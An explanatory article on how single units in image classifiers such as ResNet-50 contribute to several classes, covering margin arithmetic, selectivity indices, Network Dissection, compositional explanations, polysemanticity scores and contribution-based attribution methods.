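# How single units in image classifiers serve several classes and cause confusion between them

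## Units, class scores and what it means to support or confuse a class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Most research on how these programs work internally studies neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 object classes (such as fireboat, fountain and hummingbird), or on Places, which has 365 scene classes.

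A network of this kind consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the outputs of the previous layer. The activation is high when the image contains the pattern the unit learned to respond to in training, such as a wheel, and otherwise zero or close to it. In a convolutional network, the older and still common design for images, a layer applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, so one filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. A channel counts here as one unit because all its activations come from the same filter.

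Near the end of a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, an averaging step reduces each channel to one number. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these numbers, which form its last hidden layer, meaning the last layer between the input image and the output. The final step turns them into 1,000 class scores (or logits), one per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

### From activations to margins

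The score of class $i$ on image $x$ is

$$s_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k(x) + b_i$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$, $w_{ik}$ is the readout weight from unit $k$ to class $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant, the bias, which the class receives on every image. After training, the weights and biases stay put and only the activations vary from picture to picture. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score this way for ResNet-50, and *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) has the same formula, so age is no problem here.

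The product $w_{ik}a_k(x)$ is the unit's contribution to class $i$. Each unit has a readout weight to every class, 1,000 of them in an ImageNet network, and nothing in the design reserves a unit for one class. (This exact split into contributions works only in the last hidden layer. The output of an earlier unit passes through further nonlinear steps, and researchers have to estimate its contribution, often as activation times gradient, a method that *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes as prone to noise.)

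To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes which class ranks first, but it makes each class's probability depend on every class's score. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) illustrates this with a photograph of an elephant for which the three leading classes were all kinds of elephant. Maps of the image regions that raised or lowered each class score looked much alike for the three classes, but maps for the probabilities highlighted the ears, because the ears separated one kind from the other two.

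The natural quantity to track is therefore the margin, the score of one class minus the score of a competitor:

$$s_i(x) - s_j(x) = \sum_k a_k(x)\,(w_{ik} - w_{jk}) + (b_i - b_j)$$

Unit $k$ contributes one term to that sum, $a_k(x)(w_{ik} - w_{jk})$, which is its activation times the difference between its readout weights for classes $i$ and $j$. If $i$ is the correct class, unit $k$ is a supporting unit for $i$ against $j$ on that image when the term is positive, and a confusing unit when it is negative. The unit is neither when the term is zero, either because it does not fire or because its weights to both classes are equal.

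### An invented example

The water jets and fireboats in this example come from *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023), which uses them to illustrate a false correlation. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a unit has activation 2 on any picture containing a jet of water, and its readout weights are 0.9 for fireboat, 0.6 for fountain and −0.2 for bridge. It then contributes 1.8 to the fireboat score, 1.2 to the fountain score and −0.4 to the bridge score. The example uses two such pictures, one of a fountain and one of a fireboat. The bridge score is not used for the fireboat picture. The column for the other units includes the biases.

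| Image | Class | Other units | This unit | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fountain | fireboat | 2.6 | +1.8 | 4.4 |
| Fountain | fountain | 3.0 | +1.2 | 4.2 |
| Fountain | bridge | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fireboat | fireboat | 3.0 | +1.8 | 4.8 |
| Fireboat | fountain | 3.4 | +1.2 | 4.6 |

The network misclassifies the fountain image as a fireboat, scoring fireboat at 4.4 and fountain at 4.2. Switching the unit off corrects the error, and fountain then scores 3.0 to fireboat's 2.6. The network classifies the fireboat image correctly, scoring fireboat at 4.8 and fountain at 4.6, but with the unit off it misclassifies the image as a fountain, scoring fountain at 3.4 and fireboat at 3.0.

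The margin formula gives the same result more directly. For fountain against fireboat, the unit's term is 2 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.6, which outweighs fountain's lead of 0.4 from the other units. For fountain against bridge, the term is 2 × (0.6 + 0.2) = +1.6. So on a single image the unit supports fountain against bridge and confuses it with fireboat. On the other image, fireboat is the correct class, so the order of subtraction is reversed and the term is +0.6, which is enough to overcome fireboat's deficit of 0.4.

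On the fountain image, the unit raises fountain's score by 1.2 but lowers its probability, because it raises fireboat's score by more. Applying softmax to the image's three scores gives fountain a probability of about 55% without the unit and about 44% with it.

In ResNet-style networks, the weights alone determine which of two given classes a unit pushes towards, because activations in the last hidden layer cannot be negative. The network replaces negative values with zero, a step that *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) builds into its version of the score formula. The invented unit therefore pushes from fountain towards fireboat on every image that activates it. The image determines which of the two classes is correct, how strongly the unit pushes, and how large a lead the other units give one class over the other. Vision transformers, a newer design that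 processes an image as a set of patches, can have negative activations in this layer, and a negative activation reverses the push.

That last item matters because a confusing unit need not cause a mistake. If the other units had given fireboat 2.2 on the fountain image instead of 2.6, fountain would have won by 4.2 to 4.0, even though the unit's effect against fountain would have been the same. When a mistake does happen, the unit is not the only cause, because the rest of the network must also leave fountain only slightly ahead. The claim that a unit "confuses fountains" is therefore incomplete without the competing class and the image.

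### Where mixed roles come from

This arithmetic does not depend on what the unit responds to or why training gave it those weights. One unit might matter to several classes for at least four reasons, which are easy to mix up because they can all produce the same numbers.

The most innocent is a shared feature: the classes have something visible in common, and the unit detects it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found several such units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One responds to wheels and matters to classes in which wheels are an important part. In the version of AlexNet that learned from Places, a unit that responds to waterfalls matters to the classes waterfall, fountain and hot spring, and a unit that responds to beds matters to youth hostel and bedroom. (These units sit several steps before the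 class scores, so the margin formula does not apply to them directly; the evidence comes from switching them off.)

The pattern seems to extend beyond AlexNet, which is now a very old network. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traced the most influential units layer by layer in the transformer ViT-B-16 and found that classes with similar meanings rely on similar sets of units. A waterfall detector can reasonably support both fountain and hot spring, since other units can distinguish the two. The shared unit causes a problem only if its weights favour the wrong class while the other units respond weakly.

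A unit can also respond to several unrelated features, in which case it is usually called polysemantic. Ju and his co-authors show one in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50 with 512 units in its last hidden layer for the same 1,000 classes. They describe its features as long diagonal lines, multiple round holes and animal faces, based on the pictures that activate it most. The classes with the highest readout weights from this unit include Maltese dog and suspension bridge, which share no visual feature that a person would recognise, as well as fireboat, fountain, another kind of bridge, orangutan, manhole cover and thimble.

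In the score formula, the readout weight multiplies the unit's output in the same way whatever made the unit fire, so a dog's face adds to the fireboat score just as a jet of water would. One leading explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The ResNet-18 unit also seems to combine two causes, since the boats, fountains and bridges plausibly share the diagonal lines. This real unit raises the bridges' scores, whereas the invented one lowers them, which is a reason not to guess readout weights from how a feature looks.

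*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) defines a core feature as a pattern essential to the object, such as fur for an otter, and a spurious feature as one that the class does not require and that can appear in images of other classes. This overlap with other classes leads to confusion. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) listed the five units in a ResNet-50 that contributed most, on average, to each of the 1,000 classes. The network had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on deliberately perturbed images, which tends to make units easier to interpret. For each class-unit pair, five crowd workers looked at images that strongly activated the unit and voted on whether the highlighted pattern belonged to the object. The majority votes classed 4,370 pairs as core and 630 as spurious.

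One unit, which seems to respond to mountains, counted as core for the mountain, valley and volcano classes and as spurious for alpine ibex, marmot and ski. A unit is therefore spurious only relative to a particular class, and it can be proper evidence for another. Sharing must also be common, because the lists have 5,000 places and the network has only 2,048 units, so the units on the lists appear at least 2.4 times each on average.

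The water jet has a real counterpart in ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues report that jets appear in more training images of fireboats than of fountains, that classifiers come to associate jets with fireboats, and that they label many fountain images with a jet as "fireboat". They treat the jet as spurious for both classes, which seems debatable for the fountain, since the jet is arguably most of the object. The jet may be more like the mountain unit, which is core for one class and spurious for the other. They consider a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger a class when the object is absent. Bird feeders meet this criterion because classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without any hummingbird as "hummingbird", including some that showed bees, even though "bee" is itself an ImageNet class.

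Spurious features can also lead a network to the correct label. Singla and colleagues describe an image of a matchstick that lies mostly outside the frame, where the flame was enough for the network to label it correctly. In another image, the network mistook a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. For each class, they compared the images correctly given that label with those wrongly given it. In 84 classes, the wrongly labelled images had higher activations on the spurious units and lower ones on the core units; in 17 classes, the reverse was true. These comparisons use averages, so they cannot establish that a spurious unit caused any particular mistake, but they suggest that spurious features hurt more often than they help.

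The fourth cause is the sign of a weight. A unit with a negative readout weight to a class lowers that class's score whenever it fires, as the invented unit does for bridge. This is often useful, because a jet of water is some evidence that the picture does not show a bridge, but it also lowers the bridge score when a bridge stands behind a fountain. *An interpretation of the final fully connected layer* (2022) separated the positive from the negative weights of each class in ResNet-34 and proposed that the most negative ones mark the features most confusing for that class. The paper supports this only with heatmaps over images, which are fairly weak evidence.

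Whether a unit supports or confuses a class depends on the difference between its weights to the correct class and the rival class, not on the sign of either weight. The invented unit confuses fountain with fireboat although both weights are positive, because its weight to fountain (0.6) is smaller than its weight to fireboat (0.9). A unit with weights of −0.2 to the correct class and −0.5 to its rival lowers both scores but still supports the correct class, because at activation 2 it lowers the rival's score by 0.6 more. Ranking units by the absolute size of their weights, as *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* does to measure importance, mixes units that raise a class's score with units that lower it.

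Each kind of evidence about units covers only part of this. The images that make a unit fire show its activations and give some idea of the features behind them, but they don't show the readout weights. The class selectivity index, which compares a unit's average activation on its preferred class with its average on the rest, also leaves out the weights. Contributions include them, but ablation is needed to find out whether the answer would change without the unit, at least for units before the last hidden layer. Studies of misclassified images find the confusing units but tend to miss the rescues, which by definition happen on images that the network labelled correctly. Explaining why training produced the weights requires theory and experiments on training. Edited images are needed to tell whether a unit responds to the jet itself or to something that usually appears with it.

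## Which images make a unit fire

The most direct way to study a unit is to run many images through the network and record when the unit responds. This requires only the activations and works in any layer. Researchers can easily find units that respond to several classes this way, but it is much harder to tell whether those classes share a visible feature.

### Average activation per class

The class selectivity index reduces a unit's responses to one number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, modelled it on indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class (for a channel, they first averaged over all positions in the image) and then computed

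$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean activation across all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit has the same average for every class and 1 if it fires for one class only.

Here are two invented units in a network with four classes:

| Unit | Fireboat | Fountain | Bridge | Hummingbird | Mean of the rest | Selectivity |
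|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.43 |

Unit B separates pictures with water jets from other pictures as cleanly as unit A separates fireboats from the rest. It scores about half as much because the index counts only one of its two classes as preferred and groups the other with the remaining classes. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a unit carries little information. Morcos and colleagues make a similar point about units that carry a little information about every class. They also repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class and includes information about several classes at once.

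The size of the drop depends heavily on the number of classes. If both units had another 996 classes with an average of 0.2, as they might in an ImageNet network, unit A would score 0.818 and unit B 0.817. Even a unit that averaged 2.0 for 100 of the 1,000 classes would still score 0.68. So on ImageNet a high index is poor evidence that a unit serves only one class. (Averages hide other things too: an average of 2.0 could come from an activation of 2 on every fireboat or of 20 on one fireboat in ten.)

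Ordinary training methods may partly cause units to take on mixed roles. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with and without batch normalization, a standard step that rescales activations during training. Batch normalization lowered the units' class selectivity and raised their mutual information, which suggests that it leads units to carry information about several classes. In ablation tests, they also found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

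### Matching activations to labelled concepts

Selectivity describes which classes a unit fires for, but not which features it detects. A unit that fires for fireboats and fountains might detect jets of water, water in general, or two unrelated things. Network Dissection, a method Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for the visible concept that best matches each unit. It needs a probing dataset (images used to find out what a unit responds to) in which every pixel has labels. The original dataset, Broden, has 63,296 images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours.

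Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, set the method out in three steps:

1. Collect the unit's activations at every position in every probing image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
2. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of each image and mark the pixels above the threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's mask.
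3. Compare the mask with the pixels of each labelled concept, and give the unit the concept with the best overlap.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{mask} \cap \text{concept}|}{|\text{mask} \cup \text{concept}|}$$

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels in the whole dataset, 500 on boats and 500 on dogs, and boats and dogs cover 1,000 pixels each. The unit's IoU is 500 / 1,500, or 0.33, with both "boat" and "dog". Network Dissection would label the unit with only one of the two and leave out half of its behaviour.

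The fixed threshold also limits how high the score can be. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of all positions, so for a concept that covers 5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if the unit never fires on anything else. Low scores are therefore normal and don't by themselves show that a unit fires on other things too.

A label based only on the images that activate a unit most can be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary unit and a probing set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires only on the dogs and the cat. If a judge checks only those three pictures, "animal" fits as well as "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) also includes the animals that don't activate the unit, and gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

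They turned this into two tests, one for labels that are too narrow and one for labels that are too broad. In the first, they deleted half of a concept's labels at random and checked whether the score fell. Only five of 18 ways to score an explanation passed both tests, including IoU. Judging by the most activating inputs alone failed. Ju and colleagues also worked from the pictures that activate their ResNet-18 unit most when they described it as "animal faces". Their description may be right, but this method can't rule out that it is too broad.

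### Formulas instead of single labels

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the mask and the IoU but replaced the single label with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For the invented unit above, "boat OR dog" covers the whole mask plus 1,000 pixels outside it, which raises the IoU from 0.33 to 0.5.

They explained the units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, using 1,105 concepts. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. The search starts from single concepts and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. It then extends each by one concept, using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best new formulas, and repeats.

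Mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts, which is equivalent to Network Dissection, to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was expected, because a higher length limit still allows every shorter formula, but a 68% rise is hard to attribute to that alone. Longer formulas also distinguished units much better. Network Dissection labelled 15 units "pool table", whereas with formulas of up to three concepts, 97% of the explanations were unique to one unit. Much of the units' behaviour remained unexplained, and Mu and Andreas suggest noisy activations and concepts missing from the labels as possible reasons.

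They then inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some concepts unrelated to the others.

A formula such as "A OR B OR C" doesn't show whether a unit has learned an abstraction, meaning a shared feature that the dataset has no word for, or responds to a list of unrelated things. Unit 106 has learned an abstraction. Network Dissection labeled it a bullring detector, with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17 and includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and badminton courts but excludes football fields. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, and it got the bullring label because Network Dissection had to choose one word.

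Another unit detects vertical rails, although its formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", makes it look polysemantic. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search described them using objects that have them. Such cases were not rare. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words were not obviously related, 50 had formulas whose words were obviously related, and the other 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

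The 31% figure therefore depends on how well the inspectors spotted common features. An inspector who missed the rails would have counted that unit as polysemantic, and one determined to find a common feature could probably find "long lines" in almost anything. The figure also covers only one layer of one small network from 2020.

Beam search is another source of error. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, given some standard restrictions on how formulas can combine concepts. When concepts overlapped, so that one pixel belonged to more than one labelled concept, 10–40% of the beam-search explanations were not the best available. Some of the 2020 formulas may therefore be wrong in detail, although an inspector could easily reach the same verdict from a slightly worse formula.

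Mu and Andreas also tested whether the network is more accurate when units with better explanations are active. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that put the unit above its threshold. Across units, accuracy rose with the IoU of the explanation, with a correlation of 0.31. The relationship is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation, and it doesn't show that the well-explained units caused the correct answers. Scenes full of clearly visible, labelled objects might be easier both to classify and to match with a formula.

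The second experiment is a good reason to interpret the first cautiously. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the same correlation was −0.60. The units with the clearest explanations had learned crude shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. A unit can have a clear label because it detects a spurious feature, so a clear label does not guarantee that the unit helps the model.

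### How far to trust the labels

A unit's label depends on the probing dataset as well as on the unit. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so no search through it could have returned that description. Mu and Andreas acknowledge this limit and warn against taking the lack of an explanation as proof that a network doesn't encode a concept.

A unit's label can also change when the probing images change only slightly. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on VGG16, an older convolutional network, trained on Places365. They left the network unchanged and added random noise to every probing image, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The noise was too faint to see, but Network Dissection gave about 6% of the units in the last convolutional layer a different label. At a standard deviation of 0.05, about 18% of the units got a different label.

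They ran the same test on MILAN, a system that writes a free-text description of the image regions that most activate a unit. At the lower noise level, 29% of its descriptions changed, and at the higher level, 42% did. These figures depend on a cutoff for how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same. Even a change from "plants" to "green grass" counts as different, so the real rates are probably somewhat lower. Earlier layers were more stable. At the lower noise level, none of the Network Dissection labels changed in the layer they tested from VGG16's third block.

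Deliberate tampering had a far larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues made tiny changes to fewer than 10% of the probing images to give units new labels, altering no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range. They succeeded for 96% of the units they tested in VGG16's last convolutional layer and 99% in the last block of a ResNet-50. One unit's label changed from "bus" to "bed". Such changes don't arise by accident, so they matter mainly to anyone auditing a network with images from an untrusted source. The results with random noise are a better guide for ordinary research. They suggest that most Network Dissection labels hold up, but that a single label in a late layer is worth checking again.

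The threshold is a more basic problem for the study of confusion. Network Dissection ignores 99.5% of a unit's activations, and a gallery of top images ignores even more, but a unit doesn't have to fire strongly to change an answer. The invented jet unit moves the margin between fireboat and fountain by 0.3 for every unit of activation. On the fountain image, where the other units leave fountain 0.4 ahead, any activation above 1.33 is enough to turn the answer into fireboat. If the unit's strongest responses were around 10, the picture would never appear among its top images. (The threshold isn't essential to the method. La Rosa and Gilpin define the mask for any range of activations, and some earlier work groups a unit's activations into several ranges and explains each one.)

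People also learn less than one might expect from the images that most strongly activate a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using units from InceptionV1, an older ImageNet network. They took an image that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants looked at nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought activated it more.

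Participants who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, perhaps because the unit often responds to the most prominent object. Those who saw the photographs that activate the unit most were right 67% of the time, and those who saw synthetic images designed to activate it did no better. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, were right 73% of the time with the photographs.

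Knowing which images activate a unit most strongly therefore raised an ordinary participant's accuracy by about seven percentage points. The task was also easier than the one that matters for confusion, because every picture was among those that activated the unit most strongly, and the two patches differed as much as possible in their effect on the activation. Predicting a moderate activation on an image of another class is presumably harder.

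### A score for polysemanticity

The split into 69% and 31% required people to look at each unit. Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to automate this judgement in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and ran it on images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes. For each channel, they cut out the 50 image patches that activated it most. They turned each patch into a vector with CLIP, a model that gives an image and a fitting description nearby vectors, and then grouped the patch vectors into two to five clusters.

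The Polysemanticity Index combines three scores for these clusters:

- $S$ measures how compact the clusters are and how far apart they lie, using a standard statistic called the silhouette coefficient.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters follow the class labels of the images from which the patches came.
- $D$ measures how clearly CLIP can name the clusters. For each cluster, it is the similarity to the best-matching text minus the similarity to the runner-up, and the index uses the average over clusters.

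Any of these can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar calibrated each one against a null distribution, meaning the scores that come out of data with no real structure. They computed each score on 20 randomised versions of the data, counted how many standard deviations the real score lay above the random average, and converted the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the level of chance. The index is the product of the three:

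$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}$$

A unit at chance level on all three gets 0.125, and only a unit that does well on all three can come close to 1.

The general idea is sensible, but two of the components have problems. Gupta and Kumar say they randomise the data for $S$ by rotating all the vectors together. This leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, so the clusters should stay just as separate and $\hat{S}$ should be around 0.5 for every unit. But they report that $\hat{S}$ perfectly distinguishes real units in the last block from the null, so either their code does something different from what they describe or the calibration doesn't work as intended.

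$D$ doesn't compare the clusters with each other. Two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would score well, although a unit with two clusters of dogs is hardly polysemantic. $Q$ doesn't help here, because a wheel detector whose patches fall into car wheels and bicycle wheels would also score highly, even though the two clusters share a feature.

These problems affect the index's main finding, that units in the fourth and last block of ResNet-50 are more polysemantic than those in the third. The median unit in the last block scored higher than three quarters of the units in the third. But units in the last block tend to respond to parts of objects, such as dog faces and car wheels, while those in the third respond more to textures. Patches of object parts would follow class labels more closely, which could raise $Q$ without any increase in unrelated features. The comparison also covers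 only two late blocks, so it can't establish a trend over the whole network.

The rankings weren't very stable either. The ranking from 40 patches per unit had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the ranking from 50, and replacing the model that names the clusters gave a correlation of about 0.21 between the old and new values of $D$. The index may still be useful for finding candidates. One of its high-scoring units has top patches that divide almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage, and a lower-scoring one responds to dog faces throughout. (A related method clusters a unit's top images by which earlier units caused the response, not by what the images look like.)

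Gupta and Kumar also tested whether patches from the clusters cause the units to fire. They chose ten high-scoring units in the last block, took images that activated them strongly, and replaced the patch that caused the activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15, relative to the unit's usual range, while a patch from an unrelated unit lowered it. A patch from the same cluster had almost no effect when they pasted it elsewhere in the image.

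A patch from the unit's other cluster also lowered the activation, which is slightly puzzling because that patch, too, came from among the unit's 50 strongest responses. A patch's effect may depend on its surroundings. For example, foliage might activate the unit in a garden but not in the middle of a colonnade. The test improves on looking at top images because it changes the picture and measures the unit's response, but it doesn't measure the class scores.

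### Classes that activate the same units

If two classes activate mostly the same units, the network may have trouble telling them apart. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, built a tool called DeepInspect on this idea. For every class, it computes an activation profile: for each unit $i$, the share of the class's images on which the activation exceeds 0.5, written $P(i \mid a)$ for class $a$. The distance between two classes is then

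$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(P(i \mid a) - P(i \mid b)\big)^2}$$

and a small distance is a warning of confusion. With three invented units, fireboat might have the profile (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), fountain (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) and hummingbird (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Fireboat is 0.5 away from fountain and 1.33 away from hummingbird, so DeepInspect would expect the network to confuse fireboats with fountains sooner than with hummingbirds.

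The tool sorts images by the label the network gives them, not by the correct one. It therefore works on unlabelled images, but an image of a fountain mistaken for a fireboat becomes part of the fireboat profile, so the distance may already reflect some of the confusion it is meant to predict.

Tian and colleagues compared the distances with actual mistakes and found rank correlations of −0.55 for a ResNet-50 on COCO, whose pictures of everyday scenes can each have several labels, and −0.86 for a small network on CIFAR-10. The second figure comes from only 45 pairs of classes. They also used the tool to detect confused pairs, counting a pair as truly confused if its error rate was more than one standard deviation above the average for all pairs. The table gives the share of truly confused pairs among the 1% that each method ranked as most suspicious. The method in the "readout weights" column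 measures the distance between two classes' readout weights and doesn't use activations.

| Dataset | Activation profiles | Readout weights | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 100% | 83.9% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 21.5% | 31.9% | 1.3% |

Activation profiles worked very well on COCO, where the confused pairs included keyboard with mouse and oven with microwave, although the top 1% of class pairs contained only 31 of the 178 confused pairs. With a looser cutoff, the tool found 78% of the confused pairs, but about two thirds of its warnings were false. On ImageNet, the looser cutoff found 62% of the confused pairs but produced almost 70,000 false alarms. Only 5.4% of the warnings were correct, though this was still about four times better than chance. Tian and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the complexity of ImageNet.

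On ImageNet, the readout weights were better than the activations for identifying the worst pairs. This makes sense because a profile leaves out the readout weights. The first invented unit in the example fires on 90% of fireboats and 90% of fountains, so it adds nothing to the distance between their profiles. If it is the jet unit, its weights favour fireboat. If its weights were equal and above zero, it would raise both scores without changing the margin, and if they were zero, it would affect neither score. Its activations on every image, and therefore its selectivity, label and place in the profiles, would be the same in all three cases.

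## How much a unit adds to each class score

In the last hidden layer, a unit's contribution to a class score is its activation times its readout weight for that class. A unit in an earlier layer has no readout weights, and its effect on a class score depends on the activations of many other units on the same image. Attribution methods estimate that unit's contribution.

### Estimating a contribution from gradients

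Most of these methods start from the gradient, which measures how much a class score would change if the unit's activation rose slightly. The simplest estimate multiplies the activation by the gradient. In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the readout weight, so the estimate is exact.

In earlier layers, the gradient can change as the activation changes. Suppose a class score rises one for one with a unit's activation up to 1 and then stays flat. At activation 2, the gradient is zero, so the gradient-based estimate of the unit's contribution is also zero, but switching the unit off would lower the score by 1.

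Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by starting from a baseline image, often a plain black one, and turning it gradually into the real picture. For a hidden unit $j$, it adds up the unit's effect along the way:

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $s$ is the class score, $h_j$ is the unit's activation, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the picture). If the unit in the example has zero activation on the baseline, the method gives the correct answer, 1. The contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the class score on the picture minus the class score on the baseline, a property called completeness.

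*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduced this kind of measure for hidden units, called conductance. In an Inception network trained on ImageNet, 5 to 10 of the 5,484 filters accounted for each image's classification, and removing them changed the predicted class.

Ranking units by their contribution to a class score can select very different units than ranking them by activation. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) ranked the 4,096 units in one late layer of VGG16 by their average gradient for a class, and separately by their average activation. They kept only the best selection from each ranking and switched off the layer's other units. For chainsaws, class accuracy was 14% with the whole layer, 71% with the units chosen by gradient and 21% with those chosen by activation. For pelicans, the figures were 65%, 95% and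 79%.

Switching off most of a layer therefore made the network better at recognising chainsaws, presumably because many of the missing units had been raising the scores of rival classes. (The test covered five classes in a network that was already old.)

### Positive, negative and net contributions in ResNet-50

The most detailed recent study of unit contributions is *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, by Melander, Alaoui and colleagues. Their method, CODEC, computes how much each hidden unit contributes to one chosen output, then searches for groups of units that contribute together. They applied it to ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, computing contributions using Integrated Gradients with ten steps from the baseline to each image.

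The researchers computed contributions only to the highest class score on each image, whether or not that class was correct. Contributions to all 1,000 scores would have been far more data than they could decompose. This choice complicates the study of confusion, because when the network mistakes a fountain for a fireboat, a positive contribution adds to the fireboat score.

A channel has an activation at every position in its grid, so it also has a contribution at every position, and these contributions can have opposite signs. For example, a hypothetical channel that responds to water might add 3 to the top score at the jet and subtract 2 at a pond. Its positive contribution is 3, its negative contribution is −2 and its net contribution is 1. A channel that adds 1 at the jet and nothing elsewhere has the same net contribution.

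In the early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. This correlation weakened with depth, so the contributions of later channels were more often mostly positive or mostly negative. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which are similar at neighbouring positions, and that opposing contributions help to cancel this repetition.

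Later channels could still serve just as many classes. A channel could raise the fireboat score on one image and the fountain score on the next, and its contribution would be positive both times as long as each class had the highest score on its image. The calculation is also slightly unclear, because the main text describes separating positive and negative contributions before summing over positions, whereas a formula in the supplement sums first.

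Activations in ResNet-50 can't be negative, so they don't show whether a channel raises or lowers the top class's score, and even a strongly active channel may be lowering it. Contributions were also sparser than activations at every depth, meaning fewer channels accounted for most of the total. Many channels fire on an image without much effect on the top class's score. They may still affect the second-ranked class, whose score the main analysis didn't use.

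### Groups of channels that act together

To find groups, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active parts. The input was the list of channel contributions for one image, $c$, and the autoencoder approximated it as

$$c \approx D z$$

Each column of $D$ is a mode, a set of nonnegative weights over the channels. The vector $z$ contains the loadings, which give the strength of each mode on that image, and a threshold sets small loadings to zero. With three times as many modes as channels, the reconstruction captured about 85% of the variation in contributions, averaged over layers. Modes built from activations captured 84%.

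The autoencoder was not given class labels, but its loadings corresponded to the classes. Contribution modes matched classes more closely than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network, and more closely than single channels did.

A mode whose loading rises on a class isn't necessarily a detector for that class, though. Two modes from the seventh layer had loadings that rose on images of violins, driven by parts of the picture that included shiny wood and hands. The same parts drove them in images of other classes. Shiny wood is arguably a shared feature, while hands are closer to a spurious one, since a violin can appear without anyone holding it.

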